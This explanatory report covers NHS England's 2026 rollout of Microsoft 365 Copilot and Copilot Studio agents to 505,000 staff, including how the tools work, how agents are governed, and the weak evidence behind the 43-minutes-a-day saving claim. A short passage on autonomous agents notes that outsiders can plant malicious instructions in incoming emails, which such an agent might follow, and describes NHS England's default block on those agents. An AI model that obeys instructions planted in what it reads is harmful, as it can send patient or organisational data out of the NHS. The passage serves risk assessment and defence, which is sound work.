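# NHS England's rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff

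## What NHS England announced and who the 505,000 are

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. In June 2026 NHS England, the national body that runs the health service in England, announced that 505,000 clinicians and support staff would get access to it. Microsoft called this the largest implementation of its kind in healthcare.

Most of these people work for trusts, not for NHS England. Trusts are the NHS organisations that run hospitals and mental health, community and ambulance services. NHS England negotiates with some large suppliers on their behalf. The health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament that its national agreement with Microsoft, in place since June 2023, gives NHS organisations discounts and standard licences (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government announced in March 2025 that NHS England would merge with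 the health ministry and cease to be a separate body, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Pay Review Body written evidence 2026 to 2027*. The ministry would presumably inherit the Copilot agreement.

Many NHS organisations share one email and collaboration service, NHS.net Connect (formerly NHSmail), which provides Outlook, Teams and file storage. NHS England's web page *NHS.net Connect* puts the number of users at over 1.7 million, including GPs, pharmacists, dentists and social care workers. Joining is voluntary, though NHS England strongly recommends it. The NHS.net Connect team also ran the Copilot pilot that came before the national agreement.

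### Three products with similar names

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several things, and NHS staff may meet at least three of them.

The June agreement covers Microsoft 365 Copilot ("Copilot"), which needs a licence for each user. According to the NHS support page *M365 Copilot FAQs*, Copilot combines a typed request with the user's emails, chats, files and calendar. A user might ask it to summarise a long email chain, list the actions from a Teams meeting, draft a letter in Word or make a chart from a spreadsheet.

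NHS staff already had Copilot Chat, a separate chat tool, before the agreement. Digital Watch's *Microsoft AI trial boosts NHS productivity and frees frontline time* describes it as available across the NHS at no extra cost. The agreement added a paid assistant that works within the office programs and can use the material already in them.

Dragon Copilot is a separate product for clinical work. It records a consultation as it happens and turns the conversation into structured notes, according to *Why AI could be the best medicine for the NHS* by Jacob West, who runs Microsoft UK's healthcare business. Such tools are generally called ambient voice technology. Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust uses both products. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026) reports that hundreds of clinicians there have Dragon Copilot, while about 1,500 staff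 have Microsoft 365 Copilot licences.

Digital Health's *Manchester trust to expand use of Microsoft's AI tools* (2026) reported unconfirmed talk in March 2026 of a national deal with Microsoft for ambient voice tools as well. Neither NHS England nor Microsoft listed Dragon Copilot in what they announced in June. A month later, NHS England described AI notetaking as a separate rollout in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. In that release, it said a notetaking pilot at St George's Hospital in London was saving clinicians 47 minutes per shift. This figure is easily confused with the 43 minutes a day that NHS England claims for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the two come from different tools and different trials.

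### From pilot to agreement

The pilot appears to have started around October 2024, but this date is uncertain. *NHS Deploys Microsoft AI to Cut Administrative Burden* (Potter, 2026) places the trial in 2025, and no official start date has been found. A trial that began in late 2024 and ran mainly through 2025 would fit both accounts.

On 21 October 2025 the government published the trial's results in a press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*. More than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations had taken part. By then Copilot had over 70,000 users at more than 100 organisations in England, Scotland and Wales, according to West.

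At that stage, a trust that wanted to keep using Copilot after the pilot had to plan on paying for it. An NHS support page, *Introduction to Microsoft 365 Copilot*, told organisations that their pilot licences would run until March 2026, that no more were available, and that they would be able to buy their own from the third quarter of 2025. The June agreement instead gave each trust a central allocation of licences. For a trust that had not bought any, this is probably the largest practical difference the agreement made.

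### What the agreement includes

Microsoft dated its release Sunday 7 June 2026, and NHS England's own followed on Monday 8 June. (A reprint of NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* from 9 June has the word "yesterday" added, which settles the second date.) NHS England said it expected staff to use Copilot in these areas, among others:

- clinical administration, where it would help clinicians draft letters and help with the training of registrars, who are doctors training in a specialty
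- the work of ward clerks, including patient discharge, rotas, bed management and the analysis of service data
- the work of medical secretaries, who would use it for patient letters, meeting minutes and standard templates
- human resources, finance and procurement
- management, for board papers, briefings and organisational analysis

These are examples of expected use. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (2026) and TechRadar's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* presented them as the five roles that stood to benefit most, which goes further than either release. NHS England did not reserve a number of licences for any of these roles. Microsoft's UK text has the full list, but the international version, Microsoft (2026), omits clinical administration and the drafting of patient letters, and Microsoft gave no reason for this.

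Almost everything on the list is office work. The item for clinicians covers letters and training, and NHS England did not propose using Copilot to diagnose patients or choose treatments. But discharge processes and letters to patients can contain clinical information, and a mistake there could matter more than one in meeting minutes.

Besides the licences, NHS organisations get training and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An agent is a version of the assistant set up for one job, with its own instructions and sources and sometimes permission to act. NHS England will be able to build agents for national use, and trusts can make their own for local problems. Microsoft's examples include help desk queries, complaints, freedom of information requests and financial analysis. Another product, Agent 365, is meant to govern the agents. Microsoft promised in a press release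 that it would ensure all agents were "fully secure" and followed each organisation's policies, which is a strong promise given that none has been built yet. The Next Web put the value of the contract at roughly £120 million.

NHS England wants to reduce its staff's administrative work so that they have more time for patients. It presented the agreement as part of the government's 10 Year Health Plan and said it would improve productivity and value for taxpayers. Microsoft added a further aim in its headline, to "reduce costs". A finance officer who finishes a report sooner may save the trust money, but nurses get more time with patients only if the trust uses the saved time or money to provide it. The June releases did not explain how that would happen.

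### Clinicians and support staff

NHS England's Copilot rollout covers 505,000 staff, not all of them clinicians. The news is often shortened to say that the NHS gave Copilot to 505,000 clinicians in July 2026, which is also imprecise about the date.

*NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026), an item in a medical news digest published on 21 July, for example, describes all the recipients as clinicians in its headline. The heading in Shroff's *2MM* roundup of 3 September also mentions only clinicians, although the text below it includes support staff. The mistake is easy to make because the official material also leans towards clinicians. Rob Thompson, NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer, makes nearly the same remark about saved time in both June releases, but Microsoft's version refers to the time of "clinical staff" and NHS England's to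 that of "NHS staff".

The full phrase in both releases is "clinicians and support staff". Neither organisation defined the terms, so it is unclear, for example, which group includes healthcare assistants, and no published split between the two has turned up. This may be because of how NHS England is distributing the licences. It says each trust receives an allocation based on its total headcount, typically starting at around 2,000 licences. Nobody at national level needs to know how many will go to doctors and how many to payroll clerks to apply this formula.

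NHS England's *NHS Workforce Statistics* (2026) show 1,536,637 people working in trusts and other core organisations in June 2026, so 505,000 is about 33% of them. The count excludes primary care, including GP practice staff. This seems the right comparison, since NHS England described an allocation for trusts and did not mention one for GP practices. If practices do receive some of the licences, the true share of trust staff will be a little lower.

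The same statistics put the number of professionally qualified clinical staff (doctors, nurses, midwives, ambulance staff and scientific, therapeutic and technical staff) at 837,474. The remaining staff number about 699,000. Either group is large enough to account for all 505,000 licences, so we cannot work out the mix from these totals. The list of expected uses suggests that a large share will go to secretaries, clerks and managers, but that is only a guess.

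### When it starts and when it finishes

The agreement dates from June. The July date probably came from later coverage, and NHS England contributed to the mistake by repeating, in its July release on wider technology spending, that more than 500,000 staff "are also being given access" to Copilot. That release, which Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* dates to 3 July, did not announce a second agreement.

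The first licences under the agreement may have gone out in July, but the only source for this is *NHS Microsoft Copilot Rollout* (2026), an article on an unofficial news site, which says the first wave was due that month. NHS England and Microsoft gave no such date in their June releases. HTN's *Birmingham Community shares transformation plan aiming for productivity improvement* reports that Birmingham Community Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust planned to roll out 1,000 Copilot licences over summer 2026. This is consistent with a summer start but does not confirm one, and HTN did not report whether the licences came from the national allocation or the trust's own budget.

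The completion date is unclear because NHS England and Microsoft published different timetables. NHS England expected "rollout to more than 500,000 staff" by October 2026. Microsoft described a 12-month onboarding plan, with 200,000 users in the first six months. If the plan began at the announcement, the first six months would end in early December 2026 and the full 12 months in June 2027.

To reach 505,000 people by the end of October, NHS England would have had to add around 24,000 a week. To meet Microsoft's first target, it needs to add fewer than 8,000 a week, and at an even pace it would have reached about 160,000 people by then.

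Most press reports gave only one of the two timetables. Digital Health gave the October date. The Next Web and TechRadar reported 200,000 users within six months and all 505,000 within a year, and omitted the October date. Microsoft did not say that all 505,000 would be using Copilot after twelve months, though that is a reasonable reading of its plan. The article with the July date gave both timetables in consecutive sentences without noting the conflict.

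The most likely explanation is that the two organisations were counting different things. NHS England gives its October date directly after describing how trusts receive licences, so the date may refer to when the licences are available. Microsoft wrote of "onboarding" and "users", which suggests people who have been set up and trained. If so, trusts could hold all their licences in October while many staff were still waiting to be introduced to the tool. However, NHS England did write of a rollout to staff, which most readers would take to mean that staff have the assistant by then.

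If NHS England's total includes licences that trusts already held, these might explain a small part of the gap. Adding all 70,000 users that West counted in October 2025, some of them in Scotland and Wales, would raise Microsoft's six-month figure to only 270,000. One of the dates may also have been too optimistic, or Microsoft's plan may have started from a different day. Neither organisation appears to have explained the difference publicly.

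The figure of 505,000 counts the staff who are to have access to Copilot, which may differ from the number who use it. Once a member of staff has a licence, a Copilot icon appears in their office programs, and they may use it every day, try it twice or never click on it. A trust can therefore provide all its planned licences without anyone changing how they work.

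## How Copilot answers a request inside NHS systems

When a member of staff clicks the icon and asks for something, Copilot searches the files, emails and meetings the person can view. It gives the relevant material to a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The model writes a draft, and the user decides what to do with it.

Davenport's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) describes this sequence for NHS.net Connect. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) sets out how an organisation will use personal data, what the risks are, and how it will address them. This one dates from July 2025, almost a year before the national agreement. Microsoft has since changed some of the components, but probably not the basic order.

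### From prompt to draft

Suppose an operations manager at a trust has to brief the chief operating officer on delayed discharges (patients who are well enough to leave hospital but are still there). The manager needs the transcript of a Teams meeting on 3 November and a spreadsheet with the October figures for each ward. The manager opens Copilot in Word and types a request, or prompt, for a one-page briefing.

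Copilot uses the prompt to search Microsoft Graph, the index that links the files, mail and meetings in a tenant. A tenant is a walled-off area of Microsoft's cloud for one organisation or group, and the organisations on NHS.net Connect all share one. The search covers only what the manager has permission to view, and it excludes patient record systems, which are outside the tenant. In this case it finds the transcript and the spreadsheet.

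Copilot then sends the prompt and this material to the language model, which writes the briefing. Davenport says the response goes through further processing with the user's Microsoft 365 content before it appears in Word, but does not explain what this processing does.

The manager now has a page of text. It gives October's total as 48 delayed discharges, down 20% from 60 in September, names the two wards with the most delays and lists the actions from the meeting. The manager can accept the draft, edit it or discard it. Nobody else sees it unless the manager sends it.

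For UK users, the models behind Copilot come from OpenAI and, increasingly, Anthropic. The default is OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on its own Azure cloud, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models would be enabled by default from that date. Administrators decide who can use Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026). NHS England does not appear to have announced what it will do.

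Microsoft has also renamed the layer that supplies work data, now called "Work IQ". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Cowork* reports that Work IQ can draw on other business systems as well as Microsoft 365, if an organisation connects them. Davenport's account does not cover this.

### Grounding, and why vague prompts do worse

Grounding means finding relevant material and giving it to the model along with the prompt. The model's training text contains nothing about a meeting at one trust on 3 November. Without the transcript, it could write a fluent page about delayed discharges in general, but that would be no use to the chief operating officer. Davenport notes that grounding does not retrain the model on the user's data.

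Someone who has worked at a trust for ten years may be able to open tens of thousands of documents, but a language model can take in only so much text at once. Copilot therefore selects material by its relevance to the prompt, so a poor prompt can spoil the draft by bringing in the wrong material before the model starts writing. Davenport writes that a more precise prompt is likely to produce more precise grounding data.

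If the manager types only "write a briefing on discharge", many documents will match, including the discharge policy, minutes from previous years, training slides and possibly a leaflet about wound discharge. The transcript and the spreadsheet may be among the results, but so will many other documents. The model may then mix October's figures with last winter's, or write general statements that fit all of the documents.

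The *M365 Copilot FAQs* recommend that a prompt include a goal, context, a source and expectations. (The initials spell GCSE, the name of the exams that pupils in England take at 16.) The manager could write:

> Write a one-page briefing on delayed discharges in October for the chief operating officer, who was not at the discharge meeting on 3 November. Use the transcript of that meeting and the spreadsheet "Delayed discharges October final". Give the total for each ward, then list the agreed actions with names and dates.

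In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, users can also point Copilot to a particular document. This is probably better when they know which file is right, because Copilot then relies less on search.

A good prompt may not be enough when a document is long. The FAQs say Copilot gives mixed results with large documents in Word and advise users to limit their size. This could matter for meetings, since a two-hour meeting can easily produce a 15,000-word transcript.

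### Where errors enter

Copilot can find the wrong source. Suppose the folder also holds a provisional version of the October spreadsheet, with a total of 52. If Copilot uses that version, the draft will report a fall of 13% instead of 20%. The error is hard to spot because the figure is in a real file from the right month, and a manager who checks the draft against that file will find that they match.

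Copilot can also miss a source. A colleague may not have shared the spreadsheet, or may have given it an "Official Sensitive" label, which prevents Copilot from reading it. In the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Copilot cannot retrieve files if the browser blocks third-party cookies. Someone may also have started the transcript ten minutes late. The model can still write a complete-looking briefing from the remaining material, and the reader may not be able to tell that something is missing.

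Even with the right sources, the model may invent a fact, because it produces text that plausibly follows from what it has received, and such text is sometimes false. For example, the people at the meeting may have noted that delays fell without discussing why. Briefings usually give a reason, so the draft might attribute the drop to a new discharge lounge. It might also present a suggestion as an agreed action, or assign an action to the wrong person.

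Repeating the request is not a reliable way to check the answer. According to the FAQs, the same prompt can produce slightly different results each time, and sometimes works on one occasion but not another. Their advice is to try again later. If two drafts disagree, the manager knows to check further, but they may agree because both rely on the provisional spreadsheet.

The last error can occur when the user accepts the draft without reading it properly. Copilot displays a warning after each prompt that its responses may not be fully factual, and NHS England's acceptable use policy, which staff must accept before using Copilot, makes users responsible for checking the output. Neither measure ensures that users check it, and a warning that appears every time is easy to ignore.

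A proper check takes longer when the user doesn't already know the material. Someone who attended a meeting can quickly spot a wrong item in the list of actions, but someone who was absent would have to go back to the transcript, which is the work they wanted Copilot to save them. The summary is most useful to the people least likely to notice its mistakes. A missed mistake in a board briefing may lead to an embarrassing correction, and one in a letter about a patient's care could have more serious consequences.

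### Web search

In a separate step, Copilot can also search the web. NHS.net Connect had web search turned on by default when Davenport wrote. Copilot turns the prompt into a search query and sends that query to Bing, Microsoft's public search engine. It then uses the results to help ground its answer.

If the manager asks how the trust's figures compare with the national average, the transcript is unlikely to contain the answer. Copilot might search Bing for the latest figures on delayed discharges in England and add what it finds to the briefing. The search query leaves the protected Microsoft 365 service and could contain personal data from the prompt. In July 2025, NHS England had not yet decided whether to keep web search on.

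Web results can also introduce errors. Copilot may find figures for Scotland, or a page that counts delays differently from the trust's spreadsheet, and the comparison would then be wrong even though both numbers were correct. A manager can ask for only internal figures in the prompt, but checking where each number came from is safer.

### How a trust builds an agent

The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, makes some of these choices. The maker writes standing instructions and chooses the sources, so users do not have to do so each time.

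A trust's IT help desk is a simple example. Staff ask it the same questions about passwords and shared mailboxes every day, and the answers are in guides on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and internal web pages. The maker connects the agent to those guides and instructs it to answer only from them, link to the guide it used, and refer any other question to a person. A nurse who cannot open a shared mailbox can then ask the agent for the steps.

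The agent works much like the manager's briefing, but it searches a few dozen guides instead of everything the nurse can view. This should reduce the risk of finding the wrong source. But if the IT team has left an old guide on the site, the agent can repeat the old instructions to everyone who asks.

Microsoft offers several tools for building agents. SharePoint agents and Copilot Studio Lite are for simple ones that search material the user can already reach. The full version of Copilot Studio can also build agents that follow a set path through a conversation, connect to other systems or work inside Teams. It needs little programming, but organisations on NHS.net Connect have to prepare for it. *Onboarding to Copilot Studio*, an NHS support page last reviewed in January 2026, sets out the procedure, which is roughly as follows:

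1. The trust obtains licences for its makers and buys credits, which the agents use up as they run.
2. It buys storage and draws up a security group, the list of people who will have access.
3. A local administrator, who manages the trust's accounts, requests an "environment", a separate workspace for the trust's agents. The administrator also chooses between a basic and an advanced policy on which outside services the agents can use.
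4. Once the environment is ready, the administrator gives the makers access and they can start building.

The trust must also carry out its own data protection and clinical safety checks. The *Copilot Extensibility Responsible AI Guidance* (2025) provides a spreadsheet of questions for assessing a particular agent's risks at the start of a project, during development and afterwards.

In October 2025, following a decision by NHS England, a Copilot licence did not give its holder access to Copilot Studio on NHS.net Connect. The June agreement now includes access to Copilot Studio, so the licensing step may have become easier.

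### What the NHS agents are meant to do

In its announcement, Microsoft gave help desk, complaints, freedom of information and finance agents as examples of what individual trusts could build. It also expects agents to help with research, data analysis, HR enquiries and meetings, but it gave no example of one that NHS England would build centrally. Central agents make most sense where the rules are the same everywhere, as with national terms of employment, but a help desk agent has to know the local systems.

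Freedom of information requests look like a good fit for an agent, because members of the public often ask trusts for similar things, such as spending on agency staff. The agent could search the trust's earlier responses and published reports, find a previous answer and draft a new one. An officer would still have to check that the figures were current and decide whether the trust should withhold anything.

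Complaints about care are more difficult because they nearly always contain patient information, and the *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) does not allow agents to process patient data or clinical records. It also prohibits applying output about a person to any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person. Under these rules, an agent could explain the complaints procedure to staff or supply an acknowledgement template, but it could not do most of the work, which is reading the complaint and drafting the reply.

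NHS England may have revised the September 2025 policy since it was issued. If not, Microsoft's promise of faster complaints handling applies only to peripheral tasks. The policy restricts HR agents less. It advises against using HR records without formal approval, but questions about the leave policy don't require those records.

### Agents that answer and agents that act

The help desk agent above only answers questions. If it gives the nurse the wrong steps, the nurse wastes some time and phones the help desk. A more capable version might also open a support ticket, change who has access to the mailbox, or email the nurse's manager for approval. This would save more work, but a mistake could give the wrong person access to a mailbox before anyone had checked the change.

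Agents vary in how independently they act, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a cautious example. According to IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*, the user states an outcome, and Cowork breaks the work into a plan, runs it in the background and asks for approval before applying any changes. Microsoft did not mention Cowork in its June announcement about the NHS.

An autonomous agent starts without a user's request. For example, an incoming email might trigger it to look up a record and send a reply with nobody watching. The ordinary Copilot sequence relies on a person reading the draft, and an autonomous agent skips that step. Anyone can send an email, so an outsider can also try to manipulate the agent by including malicious instructions, which it might follow.

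NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for agents, which is separate from Davenport's, rates this risk as high. It judges harm from autonomous agents "more likely than not" and potentially serious, mainly because a compromised or badly designed agent could send data out of the organisation. NHS England blocks autonomous agents by default, which reduces the rating to low.

### Approvals and connector limits

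NHS.net Connect controls what agents can do mainly by limiting their connectors, the links through which an agent reads from or acts in other software. It blocks every connector its policy does not explicitly allow, including new ones from Microsoft. People who build agents are also not allowed to link them to an outside language model. These rules apply only to organisations on the shared service, so a trust with its own tenant has to set separate rules.

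A trust can ask for an exception. According to the *How to Guide for Copilot Extensibility Management*, last reviewed in October 2025, the local administrator must confirm, with evidence, that the trust has done its own security and compliance checks. The Technical Design Authority, which assesses technical changes to the service, formally reviews every request for an autonomous agent.

An exception applies to a whole environment, not just one agent. If a trust gets permission for an autonomous agent that files incoming invoices, every maker with access to that environment can build autonomous agents too. According to the guide, there is no technical way to stop them. The low risk rating depends on a block on autonomous agents that the trust no longer has. A sensible trust would presumably give the invoice agent its own environment, with very few makers.

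An agent made in the full version of Copilot Studio also goes through a check before release. Its maker can share it with only one other person for testing. To publish it in Teams or Copilot, the trust has to submit it to the NHS.net Connect team with a list of the people who should have access.

This central check does not cover every agent. NHS England wrote in its DPIA for agents that administrators of the shared tenant must review and approve all agent deployments. But the slightly later guide allows people who make agents in SharePoint or Copilot Studio Lite to share them directly. Makers can even publish agents from the full version to SharePoint without their local administrator's approval. The gap is less serious because the simple agents can search only what their users could already reach, but a trust may still not know how many agents its staff are using, or whether anyone has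 tested them.

As another safeguard, the acceptable use policy requires agents to use the credentials of the person asking. An agent's maker can set it up to run on the maker's own credentials instead, and it might then show a junior colleague something that only the maker should see. Even after this and its other measures, NHS England rated the risk of data passing between organisations as medium.

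### What Agent 365 controls

IDM describes Agent 365 as a platform for governing and orchestrating agents. Such software typically keeps a register of agents, controls what each one can access and records what it does. Microsoft did not say in its June announcement which of these functions the NHS would use or who would operate them.

In September 2025 NHS England reported that its security monitoring captured people's interactions with agents but lacked a detailed view of some other events, such as administrators' actions and breaches of data rules. It expected this risk to remain at medium. A full register of agents would help to address this gap and help trusts to find the simple agents that staff had shared among themselves.

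Agent 365 is less likely to help with wrong answers. An agent that gives a nurse last year's instructions for a shared mailbox hasn't broken any access rule, and the IT team will probably find out only when someone complains or checks the guide.

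## Where the figure of 43 minutes a day comes from

NHS England and Microsoft justify the rollout mainly by citing an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day. This figure comes from the 2024–2025 pilot and depends on staff's estimates of their own time.

The government first published the figure in October 2025, in the press release *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*. It concluded from the pilot, which involved 30,000 workers in 90 organisations, that Copilot "could save" staff an average of 43 minutes a day or more. The press release gives no method for the figure. The only hint is that Darren Hardman, chief executive of Microsoft UK and Ireland, refers in it to "a reported 43 minutes every day". Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* described the results as based on self-reported time savings. Participants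 estimated how much time Copilot had saved them, and nobody appears to have timed their work with and without it.

Later versions of the claim sound more certain. Microsoft kept "could save" in the body of its June 2026 release, but wrote in the summary at the top that Copilot "saved users 43 minutes on administration per day". The Next Web also reported that the average participant had saved 43 minutes a day, though it added that nobody had independently verified the figure and that the method was still unpublished.

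### What is known about the method

To judge the figure, a reader would need to know at least:

- how many of the 30,000 participants gave an estimate
- what jobs they did
- whether anyone compared them with similar staff who did not have Copilot
- whether they subtracted the time they spent checking and correcting drafts
- whether the average covers every working day or only the days when they used Copilot

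NHS England does not appear to have published any of this, and no parliamentary answer that provides the missing details has been found. Other public bodies publish such details. The Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*, for example, gives a 32% response rate for the diaries in which staff recorded their use of the tool.

Individual trusts have added little to the evidence. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) responded to a freedom of information request for a list of its AI systems, with their purposes, departments and costs. The trust named "CoPilot", without specifying which Microsoft product it meant, and gave the cost as "Free as an NHS Pilot".

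The fullest account of the method is second-hand: Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* describes Private Eye magazine's report on the result of another freedom of information request. According to this account, the consultancy Accenture wrote the evaluation and took the 43 minutes from 86 case studies, although elsewhere the evaluation gives the number of case studies as 69. The participating organisations had nominated these cases as successes. The evaluation also contains two lower figures, 33 minutes a day and 4 hours a month.

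This account needs some caution because the reply to the request does not seem to be online, and Office Watch, which publishes books about using AI, often criticises Microsoft's marketing. But the details are specific, and the figure of 4 hours a month fits the government's numbers surprisingly well.

If the account is correct, we can learn very little about the reliability of the 43 minutes from the size of the pilot. Office Watch treats each of the 86 case studies as one person, which would make them about one in 350 of the participants, but a case study could also describe a whole team. There were about as many case studies as organisations, so perhaps each organisation supplied about one, but that is a guess. In any case, an organisation that has to nominate a success will choose a good one. An average of such cases shows what Copilot can do when it works well, and is likely to be too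 high for the typical person with a licence.

Accenture also had an interest in the result, because it sells Copilot implementation to the UK government and has given the tool to its own 743,000 staff. That is a good reason to publish the report, though it does not make Accenture's figure wrong.

A recent dispute over a different NHS statistic shows why publication matters. In July 2026 NHS England announced that AI had reduced the number of people queuing on the phone at a GP practice in Sussex by 29%. Trust the Evidence's *The 29% AI miracle statistic* recounts how its authors complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which agreed that NHS England should have made the evidence available. NHS England published it in September, revealing two problems that nobody outside could have found from the press release. The adjusted calculation gave about 27.5% and, much more seriously, the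 data suggested that the AI system had already been running during the period NHS England used as its baseline.

### Five weeks a year and two days a month

The government converted 43 minutes a day into five weeks a year. Over 260 days, 43 minutes a day comes to about 186 hours, or five weeks of 37.5 hours. But 260 days is every weekday in the year, with no holidays or sick leave. Over a more realistic 220 working days, the saving is about 158 hours, or 4.2 weeks. The daily figure may not apply to nurses, but if it did, a nurse who works three days a week would save about two and a half weeks a year.

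In June 2026 NHS England led with an average saving of two days a month. A month has about 21 working days, and 21 times 43 minutes is about 15 hours, or two days of 7.5 hours. In Microsoft's release, Rob Thompson spoke of saving "nearly a day's worth" of administration every fortnight, which also matches, since ten working days at 43 minutes make 7.2 hours. These figures are all the same estimate in different units, so they don't support each other as separate findings would.

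### The 400,000 hours a month

The government's other headline number in October 2025 was a total. A full rollout, it said, could save up to 400,000 hours of staff time a month. It gave three components:

- 83,333 hours of note-taking, from over a million Teams meetings a month
- 271,000 hours from summarising long email chains, in a service that sends 10.3 million emails a month
- 13,200 hours from something it did not identify

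These add up to 367,533 hours. The government may have rounded the total up or left out a component of about 32,000 hours.

The first number is less precise than it looks, because it is a million meetings multiplied by five minutes. Whoever calculated it apparently assumed that Copilot would save five minutes of note-taking in every meeting, including those where nobody takes notes.

The email component makes up nearly three quarters of the itemised total, and it is harder to believe. Saving 271,000 hours across 10.3 million emails means saving about 1.6 minutes on each one. Many emails are only a line or two long and don't need a summary. If one email in ten belonged to a chain worth summarising, Copilot would have to save about 16 minutes on each of those to reach 271,000 hours.

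The number of emails is also strangely low. West puts the NHS workforce at 1.5 million, which would mean about seven emails per person per month. Some staff rarely use email at work, but a manager can easily send seven in a morning. The counts may cover only part of the NHS. In the same press release, the government based its estimate of cost savings on 100,000 users. For that many people, the totals would be about 100 emails and ten meetings per person per month, which is more believable. But the government described both totals as covering the whole NHS.

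A bigger problem is that saving 400,000 hours a month is inconsistent with saving 43 minutes a day. At that rate one person saves about 15 hours a month, so 27,000 people would be enough to save 400,000 hours. That is fewer than took part in the pilot, but the government presented the total as the result of a full rollout.

If we instead divide the 400,000 hours among 100,000 users, each saves 4 hours a month, or between 11 and 12 minutes per working day. This is the lower figure that Office Watch reports from Accenture's evaluation. The government therefore probably used one rate for its headline about individuals and another, almost four times lower, for its headline about the NHS. Accenture could also have obtained the 4 hours by dividing the total by the number of users, in which case the match would not be evidence that people really save 4 hours.

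The table shows the hours saved per month at each of the three reported rates, assuming 21 working days.

| Saving per person | 100,000 users | 505,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes a day | 1.5 million | 7.6 million |
| 33 minutes a day | 1.2 million | 5.8 million |
| 4 hours a month | 400,000 | 2.0 million |

NHS England and Microsoft described the total saving differently when they announced the agreement in June 2026. NHS England wrote that a full rollout could save "millions of hours of staff time per month", while Microsoft wrote "millions of hours every year". For 505,000 users, NHS England's wording fits all three rates, though the lowest, 4 hours a month, gives only about 2 million hours a month. Microsoft's wording suggests an oddly small total, because even the lowest rate would save about 24 million hours a year. Microsoft probably reused the wording from October, when the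 figure was 400,000 hours a month, or 4.8 million a year.

All of these totals assume that everyone with a licence saves the average amount, including people who hardly use it.

### Reasons to trust the estimate and reasons to doubt it

Self-reported savings have some value. The participants were doing their real jobs in a wide range of organisations, which is a better test than artificial exercises. They also knew their own work well enough to judge the time it took, as a medical secretary would after writing up the same weekly meeting for ten years. Hiring observers to time them would cost far more and might still miss some of the benefit, such as a manager finishing a report in one sitting instead of three.

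Some evidence also suggests that staff found the tool useful. West writes that people in the pilot kept suggesting new uses for it, and that a shared collection of these had grown to hundreds. He works for Microsoft, so he has good reason to stress this, but people do not usually look for more ways to use a tool that wastes their time.

Saving 43 minutes a day is plausible for someone with an office job. At the government's rates of five minutes saved per meeting and 1.6 minutes per email, a manager would save that much on a day with three meetings and 18 emails, and many managers have busier days than that.

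The people in the pilot may not have been typical. NHS England has not explained how trusts chose them. A trust with a limited number of licences would naturally give them to staff who asked for one or whose work seemed suitable. The keenest users are probably the most likely to respond to a survey, too. The national rollout will reach many people who never asked for Copilot, and they may well save less time.

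Memory is another source of error. Suppose the medical secretary used to spend an hour on the minutes of the weekly meeting and now spends 17 minutes. The saving is 43 minutes a week, or less than nine minutes a day. But when asked in a survey how much time Copilot saves on a typical day, the secretary may well think of the day of the meeting and answer 43 minutes. The secretary may also leave out the 15 minutes spent checking names and actions against the transcript, because that feels like a different task.

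Without a known comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to Copilot. Staff may have become faster for other reasons, such as better templates or more practice. By October 2025 they also all had Copilot Chat, a free tool that can draft and summarise text that a user pastes in. A trust deciding whether to use a paid licence needs to know how much more time the paid assistant saves than the free tool, and a comparison with no AI would overstate the difference.

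A sample of 30,000 participants reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't solve these problems. If most people overestimate their savings, the average will be too high however many respond.

For these reasons, 43 minutes is probably too high as an average for all 505,000 staff, though some will save that much or more. The figure of 4 hours a month is more cautious, but its evidence is no better documented.

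### How much of clinicians' paperwork Copilot can reach

The figure also depends on what kind of administration people do. To support the case for the rollout, The Next Web cited research on resident doctors (qualified doctors still in postgraduate training), who reportedly spend four hours on administration for every hour with patients. The paper came out in June 2025 and describes work from 2024, though The Next Web called it a 2026 study. Its results are less favourable to Copilot than they first appear.

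In *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* (Arab, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2025), medical students observed 137 resident doctors in NHS hospitals between January and July 2024. Each student followed a doctor for about four hours and used five stopwatches to time different kinds of task. The typical (median) doctor spent 17.9% of the time on work with patients and 73.0% on work away from them.

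However, that 73% combines paperwork with tasks that need a doctor's judgement, such as prescribing, making referrals, interpreting test results and discussing patients with colleagues. The tasks that Arab and colleagues classed as administrative, such as writing notes and discharge summaries and chasing test results, took 43.4%. They compared this with the 11.7% that doctors spent taking histories, examining patients and counselling them, which gives a ratio of nearly four to one. If we also count procedures such as taking blood as time with patients, the ratio falls to about 2.4 to one.

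Even so, 43.4% of a 7.5-hour day is about three and a quarter hours of administration, and saving 43 minutes would remove less than a quarter of it. But most of Arab and colleagues' examples involve the patient's record. The students often saw doctors looking up scans and test results by hand and writing discharge summaries. Copilot's search does not cover patient record systems, so it can't fetch a blood result or read the notes that a discharge summary is based on. A doctor could copy the notes into Word, but that takes time, and the rules on patient data may not allow it.

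Almost a third of the doctors were using paper notes, which Copilot cannot search either. Doctors with electronic records spent 44.1% of their time on administration, compared with 37.3% for those with paper. The students also reported frequent computer failures that caused delays of up to half an hour. A half-hour delay would cancel out most of a day's saving from Copilot.

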